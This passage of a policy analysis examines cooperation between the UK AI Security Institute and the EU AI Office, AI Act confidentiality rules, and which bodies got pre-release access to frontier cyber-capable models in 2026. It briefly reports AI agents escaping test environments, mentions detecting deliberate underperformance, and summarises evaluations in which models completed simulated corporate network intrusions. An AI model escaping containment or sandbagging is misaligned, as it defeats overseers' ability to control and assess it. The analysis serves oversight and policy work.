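All five partners agreed to share good practice in testing, which is the easiest thing to share because it need not include confidential information. The promises on staff and joint tests are weaker. For example, the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions the possibility of staff exchanges under the Australian agreement, but the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not, and lists the aims as information sharing, joint research and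 support for the Network. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it may have had few people to send.

Britain's agreement with Canada is the most useful for sensitive material. The two countries first announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024. In the renewed text, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. British officials can send Ottawa worrying results about a model through people and systems that already handle secrets. No EU country belongs to the group, so the AI Office could not simply copy this part of the agreement.

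The Norwegian text would be easier to copy. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two ministers promise to strengthen cooperation between AISI and a Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, and to explore other practical work. They state that the document creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much EU law as a member of the European Economic Area, and this did not prevent it from working with AISI. The AI Office could probably agree to something similar without first solving the problem of confidential information.

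### Germany as a way into EU work

The agreement with Germany is the only one of the five with an EU member state. Under the joint statement, AISI and its parent department (then DSIT) will work with two German ministries, including the interior ministry, and with Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute. The institute is new; Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* said Germany still planned to establish a national capability.

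The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the cooperation "open by design" and said that it reflected the AI Office's competences under EU law, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. He seems to have been reassuring the EU that Germany was not building a rival channel.

An enforcement agreement between the UK and a member state such as Germany would be difficult to build. Under the AI Act, only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so Germany can't order OpenAI to hand over a model and then share what it finds with the UK. If the Commission gives German officials confidential information about a provider, the Act's secrecy rules apply to them too.

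AISI can share methods through Germany more easily. Suppose it shows its German colleagues a better way to detect that a model is deliberately underperforming. Germany's representative on the AI Board could recommend the method there, and AISI would then have influenced EU practice without dealing with the AI Office. But the AI Office could also read about the method if AISI published it, so going through Germany is most useful when AISI wants to share something with allies but not with the public.

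Britain and Germany could leave the AI Office out of their cooperation on national security. EU member states keep responsibility for national security, so two interior ministries can discuss possible criminal uses of a model without involving the Commission. If AISI made several such agreements with EU countries, their governments might learn things about a model that the AI Office did not know.

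### What the AI Office may pass on

According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's preamble, everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, security interests and the integrity of legal proceedings. Article 78 turns this into a binding duty. Its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" on three conditions:

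- The exchange is necessary.
- It is in line with the relevant international and trade agreements.
- The two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

No arrangement of the third kind between the AI Office and AISI seems to be public. The EU and Britain have had an agreement on exchanging classified information since 2021, but a developer's trade secrets are usually not classified. The Digital Partnership could supply the missing arrangement.

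It is harder to say whether AISI is a "regulatory authority", a term the Act does not define. One could argue that the rule is meant to restrict secrets to public bodies that need them for oversight and can protect them. On that reading, AISI might qualify, because it is a government body, studies the same models as the AI Office, and handles companies' secrets every week.

AISI probably does not qualify, although no court appears to have ruled on the term. The ordinary meaning of the words counts against AISI because it neither makes nor enforces rules, and the UK government has shown little interest in changing that. The EU's lawmakers could have written "public authorities" if they had wanted to include research institutes. The Commission also has a practical reason to be cautious, since a developer might sue the Commission if it learned that its secrets had been shared with AISI.

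Ofcom would qualify more easily, but it does not test frontier models, and its existing arrangement with the Commission concerns online platforms. It would also need permission to pass anything on to AISI.

The AI Office could also use AISI as an outside expert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts must keep what they learn confidential and have proper security. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. AISI's voluntary testing agreements might count as such contracts. They would not automatically exclude AISI, but the provider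 could raise them as an objection.

The role would also be awkward for AISI, which exists largely to inform British ministers but, as the Commission's expert, would have to keep its findings from them. Scientists at British universities who sit on the AI Act's scientific panel can take on such work more easily, because the Commission may appoint panel members directly and they don't report to the British government.

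A developer can also agree to the exchange. Much of Article 78 protects developers' own secrets, so a developer's consent would remove the main obstacle, unless sharing would endanger security or an investigation. Some useful knowledge is not confidential. For example, if the AI Office noticed that a public hacking task contained a wrong file name, it could tell AISI immediately.

### What AISI may pass on

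British law and AISI's agreements with developers limit what AISI can send to Brussels, but Article 78 does not. The agreements' detailed testing terms do not seem to be public, though the summary of the 2024 memorandum hints at them. The British and American institutes were to share information in accordance with national laws "and contracts", so even AISI's closest partner could receive only what the developers' contracts allowed. Developers would be unlikely to accept looser terms for a body that can fine them.

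For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €600 million. If letting AISI test a model added a 1 percent chance of that fine, the expected cost would be €6 million. The company gets useful testing in return, but it can legally refuse. If several developers refused, AISI would lose access to their models and would soon have nothing new to share with the AI Office.

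This argument is weaker for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, because they have to give the AI Office all relevant test results in their Model Reports, which arguably include any findings they received from AISI. The Commission can also demand information from any provider, whether or not it has signed. If a company is honest, a report from AISI would therefore contain little that the AI Office didn't already have. The report would be most useful to the AI Office if the company had left out a weakness or played it down.

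AISI has its own reasons to be cautious about sharing information. If it told the AI Office how to defeat a model's safeguards, the Commission might use this in a case against the developer. Under the 2026 regulation, the developer may see the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted. The Commission can withhold the internal documents of "other competent authorities", but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. AISI therefore could not be certain that its private test questions would stay confidential.

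As a partial solution, AISI could ask developers, when they agree to a test, for permission to send the AI Office a short summary after the model's release. By then the developer has usually had time to fix the worst faults. Developers would still have to agree, and a summary would leave out the transcripts that a regulator needs to check the result.

### The Oxford proposals

In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues published a brief, through an Oxford University research group, on how closely AISI and the AI Office should work together on each of their tasks. They distinguished four levels of engagement and suggested ideas for each. The table gives one per level.

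| Level | Meaning | Proposal | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Teams solve a problem together | Test released models jointly | Done, in the agent exercise of July 2025 |
| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Agree on who evaluates which systems | No public agreement |
| Communication | Each informs the other without expecting a change | Share reports of incidents | No public channel |
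| Separation | Each works alone | Keep tests that need sensitive information or access apart | Apparently the normal practice |

The right level of collaboration depends mainly on how sensitive the information is and how much the two bodies would gain. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaboration where there is little to keep secret and neither body can solve the problem alone. They favour separation where giving more people access would make a leak more likely, where the burdens of cooperation would outweigh the benefits, or where the two sides have different priorities. For instance, Britain and the EU might want to set different thresholds for a local risk.

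The joint test is the proposal most clearly carried out, although the brief may not have influenced it, because the Network's members were already discussing topics for their next exercise that spring. They also carried out part of another proposal, for consistent ways to measure and report results, when they completed their guide in July 2026. Both efforts took place within the Network and involved other countries.

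The proposals that needed an agreement between the two bodies alone have made less progress. Thurnherr and colleagues saw a memorandum of understanding on evaluations as a starting point, but none has appeared. There is also no public sign that the two bodies recognise each other's test results, meet regularly to interpret them or pay for researchers to rotate between their offices.

Sharing incident reports has become more important since the attack on Hugging Face, because the AI Office has sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which AISI has no power to do. The brief treats incident reports in general as suitable for regular exchange, but it places highly sensitive ones, such as reports of cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, under separation. The 2026 incidents mostly fall into that group. A full account of how an agent escaped a test environment could help someone else's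 agent do the same.

Thurnherr and colleagues also thought the two bodies could specialise. AISI would develop new methods and test the most advanced capabilities, while the AI Office would standardise evaluations, build them into regulation and support outside evaluators. They singled out AISI's tests of weapons risks as potentially important for enforcing the AI Act. The Commission has since ordered its own private tests for those risks, in a three-year project. This costs more than using AISI's tests would, if AISI were free to share them. But if both bodies one day evaluate the same model, each body's tests could reveal a mistake in the other's.

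## Access to the newest models in 2026

AISI and the AI Office can compare their findings on a model only if both have tested it. There is no public sign that both tested any of the strongest American models of 2026. AISI usually had pre-deployment access to these models, meaning the developer's permission to test them before release. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the EU body that got to test two of them. It is separate from the AI Office and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

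### Claude Mythos in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It gave the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The partners in this scheme, called Project Glasswing, were to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

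AISI also had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and published its results six days after the model was announced. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a practice attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and said it would build harder tests with active defences.

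Two days later, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do work that previously required rare expertise. Farrell (2026) judged in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that few governments had ever reacted so fast to a new development in AI.

Governments elsewhere in Europe knew much less. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was in touch with Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

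AISI's access continued after April. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed Cooling Tower, a test involving industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The rise of 30 percentage points on the 32-step attack could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 21 points (√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.21), but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is more capable. A body that tests a model only once may therefore have outdated results within weeks, even if the developer announces nothing new.

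### The EU negotiates

On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a committee of the European Parliament that the office had held discussions with Anthropic but had no access to Mythos. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes her as saying that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Without the model, the office must have based that analysis on documents and conversations. The likely sources are Anthropic's publications and AISI's April results.

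A few days later OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model of its own, which The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* identifies as GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to LaCasse's headline, OpenAI granted access, but the article describes an offer. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company had also begun to contact member states. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, said the EU had not yet decided who would receive the model, and named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as candidates.

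Regnier contrasted OpenAI's offer with the Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic. He said those talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he avoided the question, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything by then.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice.

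Anthropic and the Commission made a breakthrough at a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. But the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model, and ENISA confirmed that it had no active access. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides also had to agree on terms and conditions (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

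The US then imposed export controls on 12 June, covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes an order to take both models offline worldwide, so the effect may have been wider than a ban on foreign users. The restrictions were brief and can explain only part of ENISA's wait. Nobody has said publicly how much of the remaining time was spent on contract terms and how much on building a secure set-up.

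On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He added that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). His confirmation came 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a week after OpenAI released Astra. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which never made Mythos generally available. The delay was about three months if counted from the June release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

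Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If it was one that refuses dangerous requests, a low score on hacking tasks might show that the safeguards work but reveal little about what the model could do without them.

| Model | AISI | ENISA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Results on 13 April | No access by early June | Talks, but no access in May |
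| Mythos 5, June | Access before release, according to a minister | Testing by 10 September | No public sign of testing |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No access at release | No access in September | No public sign of testing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tests before release | Testing by 10 September | No public sign of testing |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn | Testing by 12 October | No public sign of testing | No public sign of testing |
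| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Tests before release | No public sign of testing | No public sign of testing |

### ENISA's access and the AI Office's powers

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out what providers must do. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) notes that the power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92. That power belongs to the AI Office, not ENISA, so The Next Web is wrong to present ENISA's tests as an example of a regulator examining models under Article 55. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which means that Anthropic agreed to it.

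ENISA could pass its findings to the AI Office, but neither body has said this will happen. As a cybersecurity agency, ENISA would also have little reason to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon or evade human control, and the AI Office needs to know about both.

As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have tested Mythos, GPT-6 Astra or any of their successors itself. Speaking to journalists in Lisbon in November, Virkkunen mentioned only written questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office was still analysing companies' replies to its first requests. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, because the incident reports it had received did not give a full picture. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some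 cases from the press.

She said the Commission could still open a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU in October as "investigating" the two companies, which is true only in the loose sense that the EU was asking them questions.

There is also no public record that AISI gave the AI Office or ENISA anything about these models beyond what it published. Sioli and Regnier did not mention any British help in their reported remarks. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because officials probably would not publicise an exchange of hacking transcripts, but developers' contracts and the secrecy rules on both sides make a large transfer unlikely. Officials in Brussels could read AISI's April report, which gave success rates and the computing budget behind them, but they could not read the transcripts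 or try their own tasks on the model.

### Britain loses access to a model

On 16 June, four days after the American export controls, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. The next speaker in the debate, which is recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

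On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". In the letter, which ITPro quotes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he also said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to Techzine.

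Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be kept from AISI until an American review was complete. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". If so, AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release is puzzling. Perhaps the Americans had finished their review by then, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

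Mythos 5.1 probably fell under the same policy. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story. This suggests that Anthropic was not deciding alone who could use the model. However, British officials had told the Financial Times of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make the limits on access the company's own choice.

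British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI scientists were testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon" (quoted in The Indian Express). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had changed course after lobbying by Narayan. Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

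Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, did not show that the problem was over, because it is Google's model and the White House request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models that AISI was testing.

### AISI's December results

Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier and confirmed that AISI had tested a version before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So AISI again had pre-deployment access to OpenAI's models by the autumn. There seems to be no similar evidence yet for Anthropic's models, and nobody has announced that AISI received Mythos 5.1.

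The new test, called Zero Energy, is the kind of harder exercise AISI had promised in April. It simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to take control of the Windows computers in the research department. Unlike in the 32-step attack, AISI did not plant a route for it to find.

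Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. TRT Haber's figures for the newer model, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably describe its fastest run. De Zoete said AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

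AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. EU officials can read all of this, but they can't find out how much the misconfigured router mattered because they have no model to run.

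### Why AISI got access first

In an opinion piece for CEPA, Ieva Ilves points out that Britain had already built a body designed for testing, with secure procedures and a close relationship with the United States. She argues that Europe has the legal authority but no laboratory that companies and security agencies trust. Ilves advises a Finnish cybersecurity company, which might gain from public spending in this area. The evidence from April supports her argument. Germany's BSI cannot fine anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it could not test Mythos either. ENISA waited months after Anthropic's invitation, which also suggests that the EU had no secure arrangement ready.

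AISI's American ties explain less about its access than they first seem to. In September, the US government treated AISI like any other foreign body, despite the 2024 agreement. AISI's advantage may instead have been its good relations with American companies, which mattered a lot until the US government took an interest.

Ilves also suspects that Anthropic was wary of the EU as a regulator. The AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market, so the company may have avoided them by keeping Mythos in a closed preview. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped to draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been left out because the model was not on the market. But a closed preview may not exempt a provider from these duties. Under the EU's guidelines, even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service offered in the EU. Farrell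 adds that the Act also covers the training of models intended for European customers.

OpenAI's behaviour is the best argument against this explanation. It faced the same law and fines, yet it approached the Commission voluntarily. Anthropic, meanwhile, had signed the Code of Practice. Still, the only EU body known to have received either company's models is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which can't fine them under the Act. Anthropic specifically invited ENISA, which is consistent with avoiding its regulator. But ENISA was also the natural partner for a project to repair software flaws, and members of the European Parliament had asked for ENISA too. A model whose main danger was biological would be a better test, because a developer could not point to ENISA as the obvious recipient.

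AI Office officials themselves cited staffing as the explanation. According to LaCasse, they told Politico in April that the office had too few people and too little authority within the Commission to handle a major crisis. The Next Web reports that the team that began enforcement in August had 36 people. The Decoder also blames overregulation less than Europe's lack of an institution at AISI's technical level. Farrell works for Pour Demain, the think tank that has called for a larger AI Office, but he also makes a comparison that does not depend on headcount, saying that Britain's technical experts are close to the prime minister, while several layers separate the AI Office's experts from political decision-makers.

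Understaffing would limit what the AI Office could learn from a model more than it would reduce the office's chances of getting one. ENISA is not a large organisation either, and it received two models. The AI Office's staff had also run hacking tests in the joint exercise of 2025, though on open models, which did not need to be kept secure. A developer might reasonably worry that a small team could not keep a dangerous model secure. Journalists raised this concern in May, and Regnier promised security precautions without giving details.

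The timing of the law mattered most in the spring, because the Commission could ask for a model but not demand one until 2 August. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after that date, but Anthropic had made its offer in May. The August deadline may at most have sped up an agreement that was already on its way. The Commission has not said whether legal pressure played any part.

AISI's established testing work therefore best explains the gap in access in April, and the Commission could do little about it because it lacked the powers. Neither factor explains access in September, when the American government was the decisive factor.

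### The Commission's reply

The Decoder reports that two critics spoke to Politico about Mythos in April. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies were deciding how to handle the risks of such models.

The Commission replied that events had proved the EU right to legislate. Regnier pointed to the AI Act and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. He promised that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Sioli told the Parliament that Anthropic would then fall under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

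Other officials thought the critics were fixated on one model. Despina Spanou of DG CONNECT wanted to "de-mystify the myth that this discussion is all about Mythos". She urged member states to get on with basic protection, including NIS2, an EU law on the cybersecurity of important organisations. By May, 21 of the 27 member states had passed it into national law. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less capable models.

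This part of the reply still holds, since the NCSC gave much the same advice as Spanou in December, when it had seen AISI's results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the recommendations, which include taking old systems offline, repairing flaws within hours and practising for incidents. Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new. A government can give that advice without access to a frontier model, but the British learned from AISI's tests how urgent it was.

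Regnier's promise about August is harder to defend. An EU agency has Mythos 5, but by agreement, and the AI Office has not publicly used its power to evaluate a model. Mythos 5.1 would be difficult even for a determined regulator, because a developer that supplies a model only to American organisations can argue that it is not on the EU market. The Commission's threat to restrict the model in the EU would then have little effect.

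The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. In the dispute over agents that escaped from tests, one of its officials argued that the Act can apply to a model still in testing if the escape affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. Even on that reading, the Commission would have to wait for an incident, whereas AISI's agreements let it test a model before anything goes wrong.

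Several people have proposed ways to close the gap. Farrell wants the EU to require authorisation before the riskiest models go on sale. Ilves would build a secure European testing facility, with a confidential route under the AI Act for models that can hack. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena approves of the access but doubts it is enough, since companies would still decide when a test is conclusive. Most of those companies are American, so the US government, which asked for models to be kept from Britain in September, would also have to tolerate Hungary's teams.
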